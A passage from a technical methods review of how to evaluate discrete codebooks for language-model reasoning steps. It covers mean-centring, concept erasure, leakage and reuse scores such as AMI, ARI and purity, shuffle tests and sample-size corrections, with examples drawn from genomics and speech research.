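where q is the question part, f is the function part and r is everything else. The average over the question's m steps is q_i + f̄_i + r̄_i, with a bar marking an average. Subtracting it gives

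v_ij − v̄_i = (f_ij − f̄_i) + (r_ij − r̄_i)

The question part cancels exactly, whatever its size. In the shopping example, the total squared distance drops from 56 to 20. Grouping by operation now leaves 4, compared with 16 for position and 20 for problem, so the best two codes separate multiplication from addition. The cancellation requires the parts to combine by simple addition, so centring leaves any interaction between question and function in place.

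*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing a chosen concept from vectors, proves two results that support mean-centring. First, if all questions have the same average vector, no linear classifier can identify a step's question better than a constant guess. Second, when each step's question is known, the smallest change that makes these averages equal is to mean-centre the vectors and then add the overall average back to each one. "Smallest" refers to mean squared distance, which does not distinguish changes to the function part from other changes.

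The formula also contains the price of the method, because it subtracts the question's average function f̄ as well. Suppose the function part is +1 for addition and −1 for multiplication:

| Steps in the question | Function part before | Function part after |
|---|---|---|
| add, multiply | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| add, add, multiply | +1, +1, −1 | +2/3, +2/3, −4/3 |
| add, multiply, multiply | +1, −1, −1 | +4/3, −2/3, −2/3 |
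| add, add | +1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| multiply, multiply | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| add | +1 | 0 |

Centring works perfectly for the question with one step of each kind. In the others, the value of an addition depends on the other steps in the question and ranges from 0 to 4/3. When a question uses only one operation, centring removes the function, so its additions become indistinguishable from another question's multiplications. A one-step question always gives zero, because the step is its own average. The codes therefore still depend on the question, through its mix of functions.

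By the same arithmetic, centring preserves functions that occur once per solution better than functions that recur. Suppose a solution has eight steps, seven that recall a fact (+1) and one that chooses the answer (−1). After centring, the recall steps have a value of +0.25 and the choice has a value of −1.75. CIRF's commonsense solutions average about eight steps, so a codebook built from them could easily have a clear code for choosing an answer and a much vaguer one for recalling facts. The coin-flip solutions average exactly three steps. If each step mainly updates the state of the coin, centring removes most of that shared function and leaves names, positions and whether the coin shows heads or tails.

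Genomics laboratories have the same problem with batches, which are groups of samples processed together, for example on one chip. Each batch shifts the measurements of all its samples, much as a question shifts all its steps. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, derive the formula above with batches in place of questions and study groups in place of functions. When the groups are unevenly spread over the batches, subtracting batch averages shrinks real differences between groups. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes the extreme case, where every batch contains a single treatment and the data cannot separate the treatment from the batch. Likewise, when all of a question's steps perform one function, those steps alone cannot separate the function from the question.

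Nygaard and colleagues also point out that centring can create differences that were not there. Suppose additions and subtractions have the same function part, 0, and checks have −3. Some questions consist of two additions and a check, and others of one subtraction and two checks. Centring puts the additions at +1 and the subtractions at +2. A quantiser could then give them separate codes that match a person's labels for addition and subtraction, although the original vectors did not distinguish the two.

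### Why steps of one question move apart

The centred vectors of a question, u_1 to u_m, add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying out that square gives the sum of all the squared lengths plus the inner products of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different steps. Hence

average inner product of two steps = −(mean squared length) / (m − 1)

For add, add, multiply, the mean squared length is 8/9 and the average inner product is −4/9, which matches the formula. With two steps, the centred vectors are exact opposites. If the centred vectors have equal length, their average cosine similarity is −1/3 with four steps, and would be only about −1/35 with the roughly 36 sentences per question in Venhoff and colleagues' data.

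Centring makes each question's vectors sum to zero, so steps from two different questions have an average inner product of exactly zero. It also makes steps from the same question less similar, on average, to one another than to steps from other questions. In a problem that consists of two additions, centring removes the function part and leaves wording and noise that point in opposite directions, so the two additions will usually get different codes. This lowers any score that measures whether steps of one question share a code, which affects how to read the leakage scores for CIRF in the next section.

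Leaving each step out of the average subtracted from it only multiplies the ordinary centred vector by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of steps in the trace. This doubles the vectors of two-step questions and barely changes those of long ones, which introduces a dependence on trace length.

### Equal averages can still give the question away

Suppose that after centring, one question's steps lie at −1 and +1, and another's lie at −3 and +3. Both averages are zero, but a codebook with codes at −3, −1, +1 and +3 separates the questions completely. K-means can do this because it divides the space into many small regions, whereas a linear classifier cannot.

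Speech research provides a large-scale example and the best precedent for centring. As in the VQ-VAE work on speech, the aim is codes that match speech sounds (phones) instead of speakers. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) used a model that produces one vector for every 10 milliseconds of audio. A recording's average vector identified the speaker 95.8% of the time, so they subtracted the speaker's average and divided by the speaker's standard deviation on each axis. A linear classifier's accuracy at naming the speaker then fell from 93.4% to 14.8%, while its accuracy at naming the phone rose from 75.7% to 77.0%. But a small neural network could still name the speaker 89.0% of the time, down from 99.5%.

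The codes did improve. With 50 k-means clusters, the AMI between codes and phones rose from 0.450 to 0.488, and the error rate in telling similar sounds apart across speakers fell from 8.26% to 6.56% on clean recordings. This supports the basic idea, though speech again has the advantage of many sounds per speaker. Ten seconds of speech gives 1,000 vectors, so the average is much the same for every speaker and subtracting it removes little information about the sounds. Speaker identity was also a weaker confound to begin with. Even without normalisation, a classifier that saw only the codes named the speaker 3.4% of the time, barely above the 2.5% expected from guessing.

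Dividing by the standard deviation would fix the ±1 and ±3 example, but it needs many vectors per question. With only two steps, each coordinate becomes +1 or −1, so a tiny difference between the steps counts as much as a large one.

### Other ways to remove the question

One could subtract an embedding of the question's text from each step's embedding. This works for one-step questions and does not directly remove the average function of the steps. But the question's embedding may not equal the question part of its steps. If the question part is 3 on some axis and the question's embedding is 5, the subtraction leaves −2. The question's wording can also hint at the operation, as "how many in total" does, and then the subtraction removes some of the function too.

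Lee and colleagues tried this variant. Its results on leakage and answer accuracy, which later sections examine, fell between those for uncentred and mean-centred embeddings. But the codes shared a common direction more strongly than with no correction. Lee and colleagues measured this by dividing the length of the average code vector in the finished model by the average length of the individual code vectors. The ratio was 0.405 for uncentred embeddings, 0.497 after subtracting the question's embedding and 0.124 after mean-centring. This is probably because questions and solution steps are different kinds of text, so the subtraction adds much the same offset to every step's embedding. A constant offset doesn't affect k-means, since it moves all the points together. But Lee and colleagues rescale the code vectors to equal length before adding them to a model's vocabulary, and a common offset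 then makes the new tokens look alike.

Averaging over many sampled solutions to the same question gives a steadier estimate of what its steps share. It also weakens the repulsion between steps, because with ten four-step solutions the m − 1 in the formula becomes 39 instead of 3. However, the average still reflects the question's usual mix of functions, so if every solution uses only addition, centring still removes addition. Sampling more varied solutions would help more than sampling a larger number. Goudarzi and colleagues wrote 130 prompts that request different valid approaches to 50 mathematics problems. They used these to test their clusters, but the same kind of prompt could give each question a more balanced set of functions before centring.

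A shrunken, or random-effects, mean subtracts only part of the question's average, and less of it when the question has few steps. After centring the whole data set on zero, one multiplies the question's average by

w = (variance between question parts) / (variance between question parts + variance between steps / m)

Suppose the variance is 4 between question parts and 1 between steps, so w is 8/9 for a two-step question. If the question part is +2 and both steps are additions, each adding +1 to its own vector, both vectors start at 3. Shrinkage reduces each vector to 1/3, of which 2/9 comes from the question and 1/9 from the function. It keeps a ninth of both parts because a shared function and a shared subject can't be distinguished when they lie on the same axis.

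The method is more useful when it estimates w separately for each direction. If questions differ far more than the steps within them along a direction, w is close to 1 and the question part almost disappears. If a direction carries only the function, and functions are spread randomly over questions, the question averages vary no more than expected by chance. The estimated w is then close to 0, and two additions in one question keep their function part. But functions are not spread randomly over real questions. A question about a shopping bill, for example, tends to contain several additions. The more functions cluster by question, the more of the function part the method will attribute to the question.

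It is also possible to estimate the question's offset and the codes together. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* uses the name "one-step" for methods that combine correction and analysis in this way. Applied to codes, the idea would be to minimise the total of

‖v_ij − a_i − e‖²

where a_i is an offset for question i and e is the code assigned to the step. In addition to the usual k-means updates, the algorithm would repeatedly set a_i to the average of what the codes leave unexplained. With codes at +1 and −1, this recovers the exact question part for add, add, multiply, so its additions stay at +1 instead of shrinking to +2/3. For add, add it has no unique answer. Two additions with offset q fit exactly as well as two multiplications with offset q + 2.

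Subtracting each step from the next cancels the question part without estimating anything. The result describes a transition between operations. Going from addition to multiplication gives −2, the reverse gives +2, and repeating either operation gives 0. A check after an addition would differ from a check after a multiplication, so a single reusable function would be spread over several codes. Each difference also contains the noise of two steps, and a one-step question has no difference to compute. These codes may be useful for studying how reasoning moves from one operation to the next, but they should not be labeled as operations.

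Linear concept erasure, the method that Fan and colleagues used on document sources, removes whole directions from the space. *LEACE* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the labels, and then undoes the rescaling. Erasing N labels removes at most N − 1 dimensions. To erase 18 part-of-speech labels from a language model's hidden states, it removed 17 dimensions. An older method removed 360 without fully erasing the labels.

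This makes erasure poorly suited to removing individual questions. CIRF has 38,334 training questions and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so the question averages would almost certainly span every dimension, and erasing them would map all steps to a single point. Mean-centring avoids this because it subtracts each question's own average from its steps and deletes no direction from the data set as a whole. Erasure works better for coarser confounds because it removes few dimensions, at most four for CIRF's five data sets and one for the two models that wrote the solutions. It can also remove a constant difference between the two models' solutions. Centring leaves that difference in place if both models' solutions to a question are pooled before averaging.

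Erasure has the same weakness as centring when the confound and the function are correlated. If multiplication occurs only in the arithmetic data sets, a direction that separates the data sets will partly be a direction for multiplication. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can distort information one wants to keep. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses a variant called SPLINCE that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task labels. For reasoning steps, those would be function labels, so the codes would no longer be discovered without using such labels.

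*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) removes the confound without labels by clustering the embeddings and erasing whatever distinguishes the clusters. If the clusters match the true sources, the result is the same as with labels. This is risky for reasoning steps, because if the most distinct clusters correspond to functions, the method will erase the functions.

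A simpler option for text-based codes is to edit the text before computing vectors. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) replaces every number with the same placeholder, so that the clusters of steps in written arithmetic do not depend on the operands. The method leaves the other words in place, and the study had to cluster addition and subtraction separately because their vocabularies produced different groupings. In word problems, one would also have to mask nouns such as "bananas" and "coats", which might also remove words such as "each" that signal the operation.

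### Corrections that use function labels

Since the average function causes most of the trouble, one could label the functions first, estimate question and function effects together, and subtract only the question effect. Nygaard and colleagues found that the equivalent correction in genomics can produce false confidence. They reanalysed a comparison of 34 samples for a multiple sclerosis drug and 11 for a generic version. Several of the 17 chips held samples from only one treatment. After a correction that preserved the differences between treatments, 2,011 genes appeared to differ. When they instead included the chip in the statistical model that tested for differences, 11 genes did.

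The correction estimates the batch effects with some error, which the later analysis ignores. For example, if the first batch has one sample from group A and five from group B, and the second has the reverse, the 12 samples compare the groups only as precisely as about 6.7 samples from a balanced design. An analysis that ignores the batches counts all 12. Collecting more samples in the same proportions does not change the ratio of effective to actual samples. For codes, function labels that helped shape the vectors also cannot serve as an independent test of the codes.

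Correction can also affect the stability of clusters. In *Reassessment of Reliability and Reproducibility for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Subtyping*, uncorrected samples formed a separate cluster for each data set, so some correction was necessary. But removing the differences between measurement platforms made the clusters less stable. A codebook that passed a seed test before centring therefore needs to be tested again afterwards.

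Nygaard and colleagues also describe a check that transfers easily to reasoning steps. They replaced the real measurements with random numbers, kept the arrangement of groups and batches, and ran the usual correction and test, which found differences between groups far too often. To check a codebook this way, one would replace each step vector with random numbers, keep the real questions and function labels, and repeat the centring, clustering and scoring. Random vectors contain no information about functions or questions, so any agreement with the function labels beyond chance, or any leakage score below chance, must come from the procedure.

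## Measuring what the codes reveal about the question and about the function

To find out how far codes depend on the question, a researcher can count how many steps of each question fall under each code. These are the counts for two of the groupings of the shopping problems:

| Grouping | Code | Banana steps | Coat steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By problem | A | 2 | 0 |
| By problem | B | 0 | 2 |
| By operation | A (multiplication) | 1 | 1 |
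| By operation | B (addition) | 1 | 1 |

The question determines a step's code if the codes group steps by problem, but doesn't help predict it if they group steps by operation. Several scores measure this difference, but some become hard to interpret with thousands of short solutions instead of two.

### Scores for a table of counts

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is. If p(c) is the share of steps with code c, the entropy of the codes in bits is

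H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Two equally common codes have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and 128 have 7 bits. Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty from knowing the question Q:

I(C; Q) = H(C) − H(C | Q)

H(C | Q) is the entropy of the codes within each question, averaged over questions weighted by their number of steps. The mutual information is 1 bit when the codes group steps by problem and 0 when they group steps by operation.

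Short solutions produce some mutual information by accident. Suppose we deal the codes A, A, B and B at random to the four shopping steps. In a third of the deals both banana steps get the same code, which gives 1 bit, and in the rest the mutual information is 0. The average is therefore 1/3 of a bit, although the codes have nothing to do with the questions. Adjusted mutual information (AMI), which Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, analyse along with related scores, subtracts this average:

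AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½[H(C) + H(Q)] − E[I])

E[I] is the average mutual information over all ways of assigning the codes to steps while keeping each code's count fixed. Some versions use the larger of the two entropies instead of their mean. The grouping by problem has an AMI of 1, and the grouping by operation has (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or −0.5. A negative value means that steps from the same question share codes less often than expected by chance.

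The Rand index works with pairs of steps. It is the share of all pairs on which the two groupings agree, either because both put the two steps together or because both keep them apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects it for chance in the same way:

ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI])

Purity takes the number of steps each code has from its most common question, adds these numbers up and divides by the total number of steps. Lee and colleagues also report two simpler scores for CIRF, the share of questions whose steps all get a single code and the average number of distinct codes per question. The shopping example gives these values:

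| Score against the question | By problem | By operation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| AMI | 1 | −0.5 |
| ARI | 1 | −0.5 |
| Purity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Questions with a single code | 100% | 0% |
| Distinct codes per question | 1 | 2 |

The grouping by position also puts one step of each question under each code, so it gets the same six scores as the grouping by operation. Codes that have nothing to do with function can therefore score well.

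### When the groups are many and small

Vinh and colleagues stress that correcting for chance matters most when there are few data points relative to the number of groups. Steps grouped by question are an extreme case, since CIRF's training data has 38,334 questions with an average of about 4.5 steps each. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) describe an even more extreme case in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. If an algorithm puts every item in its own group, its mutual information with any other grouping reaches the maximum, even though the algorithm has found no structure in the data.

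Chance agreement matters much less for function labels because there are only a few of them, each with many steps. Okcu and colleagues found a score of 0.131 between their codes and function labels without correcting for chance, but a correction would barely change it. With 12 codes, 20,366 sentences and even ten labels, random codes would share only about 0.004 bits of mutual information with the labels.

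Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI when the reference groups are large and about equal in size, and AMI when they are unequal and some are small. The mathematical topics in Goudarzi and colleagues' study, with up to 200 problems each, fit the conditions for ARI. The ARI with topic was 0.38 for their text-based clusters and 0.10 for their activation-based clusters. When the reference groups are questions, they fit the conditions for AMI much better.

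A larger example shows what goes wrong with the other scores. Take 200 questions with two steps each, and four codes with 100 steps each. Leakage is greatest when both steps of every question share a code, and lowest when they never do:

| Score against the question | Always share a code | Never share a code |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| ARI | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| AMI | 0.21 | −0.07 |

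The Rand index barely changes, because nearly all its agreements are pairs of steps that come from different questions and have different codes. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) warns that it is close to 1 for almost any reasonable clustering. ARI sets chance agreement to 0, but its highest possible value here is 0.015, so a reader who expects a scale from 0 to 1 would mistake total leakage for none. AMI has the widest range of the three, but its maximum here is only 0.21. It can reach 1 only if the two groupings are identical, which is impossible with four codes and 200 questions.

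Chance can also be defined in different ways. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) points out that AMI and ARI both assume a way of generating random groupings, usually one that keeps every group's size fixed. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) derives alternatives that fix only the number of groups or impose no constraints. For codes, fixing the sizes seems sensible because it separates dependence on the question from the effect of some codes being common.

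Purity has a low ceiling that is easy to calculate. Suppose N steps fall under K codes and every question has m steps. A code can get at most m steps from any one question, so the K codes together get at most Km steps from their most common questions. Hence

purity ≤ Km / N = (steps per question) / (steps per code)

In the example above, with two steps per question and 100 steps per code, the maximum purity is 2%, so even total leakage would look like no leakage. When solutions differ in length, m has to be the length of the longest solution.

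Purity towards a few large groups has the opposite problem, because its lowest possible value can be high. *Learning How to Cube* (2026), a study that includes language models' reasoning about logic problems, clustered 2,000 reasoning texts, 400 from each of five runs, and tested whether the clusters reflected the run that produced each text. The paper reports that every run contributed between 21% and 31% of every cluster. Five shares of at least 21% would add up to more than 100%, so the range presumably describes the largest share in each cluster. In that case the clusters depend little on the run, since even an equal split gives a largest share of 20%. Among Goudarzi and colleagues' five sources, the grade-school problems have only one topic label, so any cluster made from them alone has a topic purity of 100%.

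### CIRF's leakage scores

Lee and colleagues report scores for CIRF codebooks with 128 codes, built from three kinds of step embedding:

| Step embedding | AMI with question | Purity | Questions with a single code | Distinct codes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred | 0.113 | 0.010 | 7.0% | 3.28 |
| Minus the question's embedding | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 4.03 |
| Mean-centred | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.0% | 4.55 |

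All four scores move in the direction Lee and colleagues want, and they conclude that mean-centring suppresses question-specific bias while preserving reusable functions. The table supports the claim about bias but provides no evidence that reusable functions are preserved, because none of the scores uses information about functions.

The uncentred codes depend on the question more than their AMI of 0.113 suggests. The published averages imply about 173,000 steps in the training data. If the 128 codes were equally common, their entropy would be 7 bits, and the entropy of the questions would be about 15 bits. Codes assigned at random would have about 4.7 bits of mutual information with the question, because a solution with four or five steps can use only four or five of the 128 codes. Even if every solution used a single code, the AMI would be only about 0.36, so 0.113 is roughly a third of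 the maximum.

The purity scores are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues don't give the number of steps behind the table. If the scores came from all 173,000 training steps, there would be about 1,350 steps per code, and a purity of 0.010 would require a typical code to contain 13 or 14 steps from a single question. CIRF's solutions are usually much shorter than that, so either the scores come from fewer steps or many codes contain most of an unusually long solution. The purity column is therefore best read only as a ranking.

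Mean-centring improves these scores whether or not the vectors contain anything about functions, because it pushes steps of the same question apart, as the previous section showed. The scores are a useful check that the subtraction worked as intended, but codes assigned at random would score about as well. Random codes have an expected AMI of 0 by definition, and with 128 equally common codes they would give about 4.4 distinct codes per question.

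The mean-centred codebook may be splitting single functions across several codes. It gives 4.55 distinct codes per question, while the published averages imply about 4.5 steps per question. A solution can't have more codes than steps, so the small excess must come from rounding or from a slightly different set of solutions. Nearly every step in a solution therefore seems to get a different code, even though solutions repeat operations. If one code stood for addition, a solution that adds twice would use it twice. With 128 codes, addition could be spread over several of them, such as one for adding prices and another for adding up objects. Lee and colleagues treat more distinct codes as better, which is reasonable when the concern is that all of a solution's steps will get the same code. Beyond that point, a higher number could mean that the codebook is splitting functions.

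### Two data sets that never share a code

Codes can depend strongly on the kind of question even when their AMI with the question is zero. Suppose there are two data sets of 100 questions, with two steps per question. Every question uses codes 1 and 2 once each in the first data set, and codes 3 and 4 once each in the second.

The four codes are equally common, so H(C) is 2 bits. Within a question there are two equally likely codes, so H(C | Q) is 1 bit, and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. To find the chance level, imagine dealing the 400 codes out at random. A question's two steps get different codes with probability 300/399, or about 0.75, and the question then has an entropy of 1 bit. Otherwise its entropy is 0. The expected mutual information is therefore 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 bits. The entropy of the 200 questions is 7.64 bits, which gives

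AMI = (1 − 1.25) / (½[2 + 7.64] − 1.25) ≈ −0.07

Each code in this codebook reveals which data set its step came from, and the AMI between code and data set is about 0.67. The codebook is still flawless by the scores in CIRF's table. Its AMI with the question is below chance, no question has only one code, every question has as many distinct codes as steps, and purity is as low as it can be.

Even 0.67 understates the dependence, because the code completely determines the data set. The score is below 1 because each data set uses two codes, which raises the entropy of the codes and therefore the denominator. Jerdee and colleagues argue for dividing by the entropy of the reference grouping alone, which here is the data set, and that gives 1 bit out of 1. Their more general reason is that when the denominator depends on the grouping being evaluated, a comparison of several codebooks measures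 each one on a different scale.

A codebook like this one can still arise after mean-centring. If the centred steps of one data set all lie near ±1 and those of the other near ±3, as with the two questions in the previous section's example, the codes will identify the data set.

With a codebook as large as CIRF's, AMI with the question would barely reflect the problem. Suppose the commonsense, coin-flip and arithmetic questions had separate sets of codes, sized in proportion to their numbers of steps, and each step got a random code from its own set. On the rough counts above, the AMI with the question would be only about 0.01. It could fall to the 0.000 in CIRF's table if steps in the same solution were slightly less likely to share a code than under this random assignment.

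CIRF's example codes give some reason to suspect that this is happening. Lee and colleagues list five frequent codes with three steps each:

| Code | Steps | Their name for it | Subjects of the three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3,528 | Choose answer | options such as "(C) dribble" |
| 18 | 3,335 | Commonsense | attics, beaches, army captains |
| 23 | 3,051 | Multiplication or division | bananas, statues, pairs |
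| 16 | 2,745 | Addition | clothes, savings, peaches |
| 3 | 2,635 | Subtraction | a wallet, insurance, bare numbers |

Only one of the five training data sets, the commonsense one, consists of multiple-choice questions. All three examples of "choose answer" pick a lettered option, and the "commonsense" examples seem to come from the same data set. The other three codes look tied to arithmetic. Within arithmetic, the examples are encouraging because the operation stays the same while the subjects vary. But none of the examples show a code that appears in both commonsense and arithmetic questions, and such a code would be much better evidence of reuse.

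It isn't clear that these examples come from the codebook in the leakage table. All five code numbers are below 32, which suggests a codebook with 32 codes instead of 128. But 32 codes sharing 173,000 steps would average about 5,400 steps each, which would make all five "frequent" codes rarer than average. Lee and colleagues do not report how well the codes agree with the data sets, so the question remains open. Also reporting the AMI between code and data set would largely answer it.

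A high value could still have two interpretations, because part of the dependence on the data set may be a dependence on function. For example, choosing a lettered option is a real operation, but only questions with options require it. To separate the two kinds of dependence, we need function labels, which people or language models can supply (the next section discusses how).

### Code and function within one question

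One way to remove the influence of the question is to compare steps only with other steps of the same question. The corresponding score is the conditional mutual information between code and function F:

I(C; F | Q) = Σ (m_q / N) · I_q(C; F)

where m_q is the number of steps in question q, N is the total number of steps, and I_q is the mutual information calculated from that question's steps alone. The topic and the data set are constant within a question, so neither can contribute directly.

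Unfortunately, short solutions distort this score badly. Take a solution with the steps add, add, multiply, multiply. Here are three ways to assign codes to it, with the average over all ways of shuffling the codes within the solution:

| Codes | I_q | Average after shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 1 bit | 1/3 bit | 2/3 bit |
| A, B, A, B | 0 bits | 1/3 bit | −1/3 bit |
| A, B, C, D | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

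In the last row every step has its own code, so the code trivially determines the function and the uncorrected score is perfect. Subtracting the shuffled average corrects for this, but the corrected score can't detect anything in solutions where no code repeats. Most of CIRF's solutions at K = 128 seem to be like this.

A better version pools the questions before calculating the mutual information. We compute the ordinary I(C; F) over all steps, then repeatedly shuffle the codes within each question and recompute it. The score is the unshuffled value minus the average shuffled value. Suppose codes 1 and 3 in the two-data-set example always mark additions, codes 2 and 4 always mark multiplications, and each question has one addition and one multiplication. The unshuffled value is 1 bit. After shuffling, each code marks about as many additions as multiplications, and the value drops to less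 than 0.01 bits. Pooling works because it checks whether a code has the same function in many questions, which a calculation within a single question cannot do.

Comparing with the shuffled average also shows when high mutual information between code and function is misleading. Suppose one data set contains only additions and the other only multiplications, and the codes identify only the data set. The ordinary mutual information is again 1 bit. Shuffling within questions leaves it at 1 bit because both steps of every question have the same function. The difference between the ordinary and shuffled values is therefore 0.

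The pooled score still gives codes 1 and 3 credit for marking additions, even though additions in the two data sets never share a code. It shows that the codes separate functions within questions, but reuse also requires the same function to get the same code in both data sets.

### Four kinds of pairs

Reuse and leakage can both be measured by asking how often two steps share a code. The two steps may come from the same question or from different ones, and may have the same function or different ones, which makes four cells. Two differences between cells are particularly useful:

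reuse = P(same code | different question, same function) − P(same code | different question, different function)

leakage = P(same code | same question, different function) − P(same code | different question, different function)

Reuse and leakage both subtract the sharing rate of pairs with different questions and different functions. This rate reflects how many codes there are and how common each one is. In the shopping example, grouping by operation gives a reuse of 1 and a leakage of 0, and grouping by problem gives the reverse. Grouping by position gives −1 for both, because the only steps that share a code have different questions and different functions. Reuse and leakage therefore distinguish grouping by operation from grouping by position, which the six scores against the question could not do.

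Real codebooks will fall in between. Suppose a codebook has one code for addition, one for multiplication, and one for each of five equally common topics. Each question has a single topic. A step gets the code for its function with probability 0.6 and the code for its question's topic otherwise.

Two additions from different questions both get the addition code with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both get topic codes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and these match one time in five, which adds 0.032. The cell is therefore 0.392. An addition and a multiplication from different questions can share only a topic code, which gives 0.032. If they come from the same question their topics always match, so the value is 0.16. Two additions from the same question share a code with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The full table, rounded, is:

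| | Same function | Different function |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Different question | 0.39 | 0.03 |

Reuse is 0.392 − 0.032 = 0.36, and leakage is 0.16 − 0.032 = 0.128. These codes depend more on the function than on the question, but they do depend on both, and a single score would have combined the two effects.

Neither difference uses the upper left cell, but that cell helps detect side effects of centring. Two additions from the same question should share a code at least as often as two additions from different questions. If the value in the upper left cell is smaller than the value below it, something is making steps from the same question less likely to share a code.

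The bottom row can also be divided by data set. In the two-data-set example, with codes 1 and 3 for additions and codes 2 and 4 for multiplications, reuse is just under 0.5 and leakage is 0, which looks respectable even though additions from different data sets never share a code. All of the additions' reuse comes from different questions in the same data set, where they always share a code. Comparing questions within a data set tests reuse on new questions, while comparing across data sets tests reuse on new kinds of question, so any claim about transfer should report both.

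Counting pairs gives long solutions and common functions too much weight. A solution with 36 sentences contributes 630 pairs to the top row, while one with four steps contributes six. Common functions dominate the left column in the same way. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* notes a similar weakness in ARI, which mostly reflects agreement on the biggest clusters when sizes are unequal. Calculating the rates separately for each question or function and then averaging them fixes this, although the rates for rare functions will be noisy.

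These differences are also hard to compare between codebooks of different sizes. If a codebook with 32 codes split addition evenly over four of them, two additions would share a code only a quarter of the time, so reuse for additions would be at most 0.25 even if those four codes were used for nothing else. A researcher who considers such a split acceptable can merge the codes that have the same function and recalculate the scores, provided that they choose which codes to merge on one set of questions and calculate the scores on another.

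### What to shuffle

Shuffling can also test whether a score could have arisen by chance. The choice of shuffle determines which explanation the test can rule out:

| Shuffle codes among | This preserves | A high score could still come from |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | how common each code is | question, topic, position or function |
| Steps of the same question | which codes each question uses | position or function |
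| Steps with the same number in the same data set | how codes relate to position and data set | question, topic or function |

The second shuffle does not rule out position as an explanation, because functions have typical places in a solution. If "choose an answer" always comes last, a code that only marks the last step will agree with it, and shuffling within the question will destroy that agreement. The position code would then appear to capture a function. The third shuffle avoids this mistake by comparing the last step of one solution with the last steps of others. Each shuffle leaves different explanations open, so it is worth running at least the last two.

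The p-value is the share of all scores, real and shuffled, that are at least as high as the real score. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which occurs when every shuffled score is below the real one. If a researcher tested 128 useless codes separately, about six would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, includes Holm's correction for cases like this. For 128 tests, the correction first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/128, or about 0.0004, so no code can pass with fewer than 2,559 shuffles.

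A shuffled baseline can also be too easy to beat. Goudarzi and colleagues compared their k-means clusters with 200 random groupings that had the same cluster sizes. They scored each grouping by its silhouette, which is high when points lie closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The k-means clusters scored higher in every comparison, for all 40 combinations of model and problem source. But k-means chooses clusters to be compact, so it would also beat random groupings on data with no clusters. A harder test would be to run k-means on generated data without clusters and compare the silhouette with that of the real data. The paper's tests with judges and changed prompts are much better evidence, because k-means does not optimise for the results of either.

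### Counting questions instead of steps

Even a correct score has an uncertain value, and the number of steps makes it look more precise than it is. Steps of the same question share a topic, a writer and often an error, so a second step from the same question adds less information than a step from a new one. If every question has m steps and results within a question have correlation ρ, then N steps are worth roughly

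N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose there are 5,000 steps, five per question, and ρ is 0.5. The denominator is 3, so the effective sample size is about 1,667. If 60% of the steps have the code that their function predicts, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.4 percentage points, where the full 5,000 would suggest 1.4.

The correlation depends on the quantity measured. For Parupudi's correctness rates it is 1, so the effective sample size is the number of problems. Venhoff and colleagues collected 430,122 sentences, about 36 per question, which at a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about 23,500 independent sentences. Neighbouring steps in a long trace are probably more alike than distant ones, so a single correlation is an approximation.

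Resampling whole questions avoids having to estimate the correlation. *evalci* does this for answers that share a question or a passage. For codes, one would draw questions with replacement until there are as many as in the data, keep all the steps of each drawn question, and recalculate reuse and leakage. The middle 95% of the values from a thousand draws gives an interval. Some questions will appear twice in a draw, and each step has the same code in both copies. The calculation has to leave out pairs between copies, or it will count them as reuse across different questions.

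This works well with thousands of questions and less well with a few dozen. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals can fail in small evaluations, even when adjusted for groups of related questions. An evaluation with many steps or prompts can still have few distinct questions. For instance, Goudarzi and colleagues' test with changed prompts used 280 prompts per model, but these were variations on only 50 problems.

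## Function labels, baselines and held-out questions

To calculate reuse and leakage, a researcher needs a function label for every step, from a source that does not use the codes. The labels can come from programs attached to the problems, a generator that writes problems with known operations, people, or a language model judge. Each source has its own typical errors, and some of these errors make bad codes score better.

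### Labels from programs and generators

Some collections of problems come with a program for each solution. MathQA, for example, links word problems to executable programs of operations, as Goudarzi and colleagues describe it. For the coat problem, such a program could be "add 40 and 30, then multiply the result by 2". Anyone can tell from this program that the solution contains one addition and one multiplication, without interpreting the wording of a step.

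However, the program comes with the problem, and the model may solve the problem another way. It could calculate 2 × 40 = 80 and 2 × 30 = 60, then add the results. A researcher can match steps to program lines by their results, so a step that produces 70 is labelled as the addition. The step that produces 80 matches no line and stays unlabelled. If the researcher drops unlabelled steps, the test covers only solutions that follow the program. These programs also have no lines for restating the question or checking a result, so researchers can use them to test codes for arithmetic but not for most of the categories that Venhoff and colleagues found.

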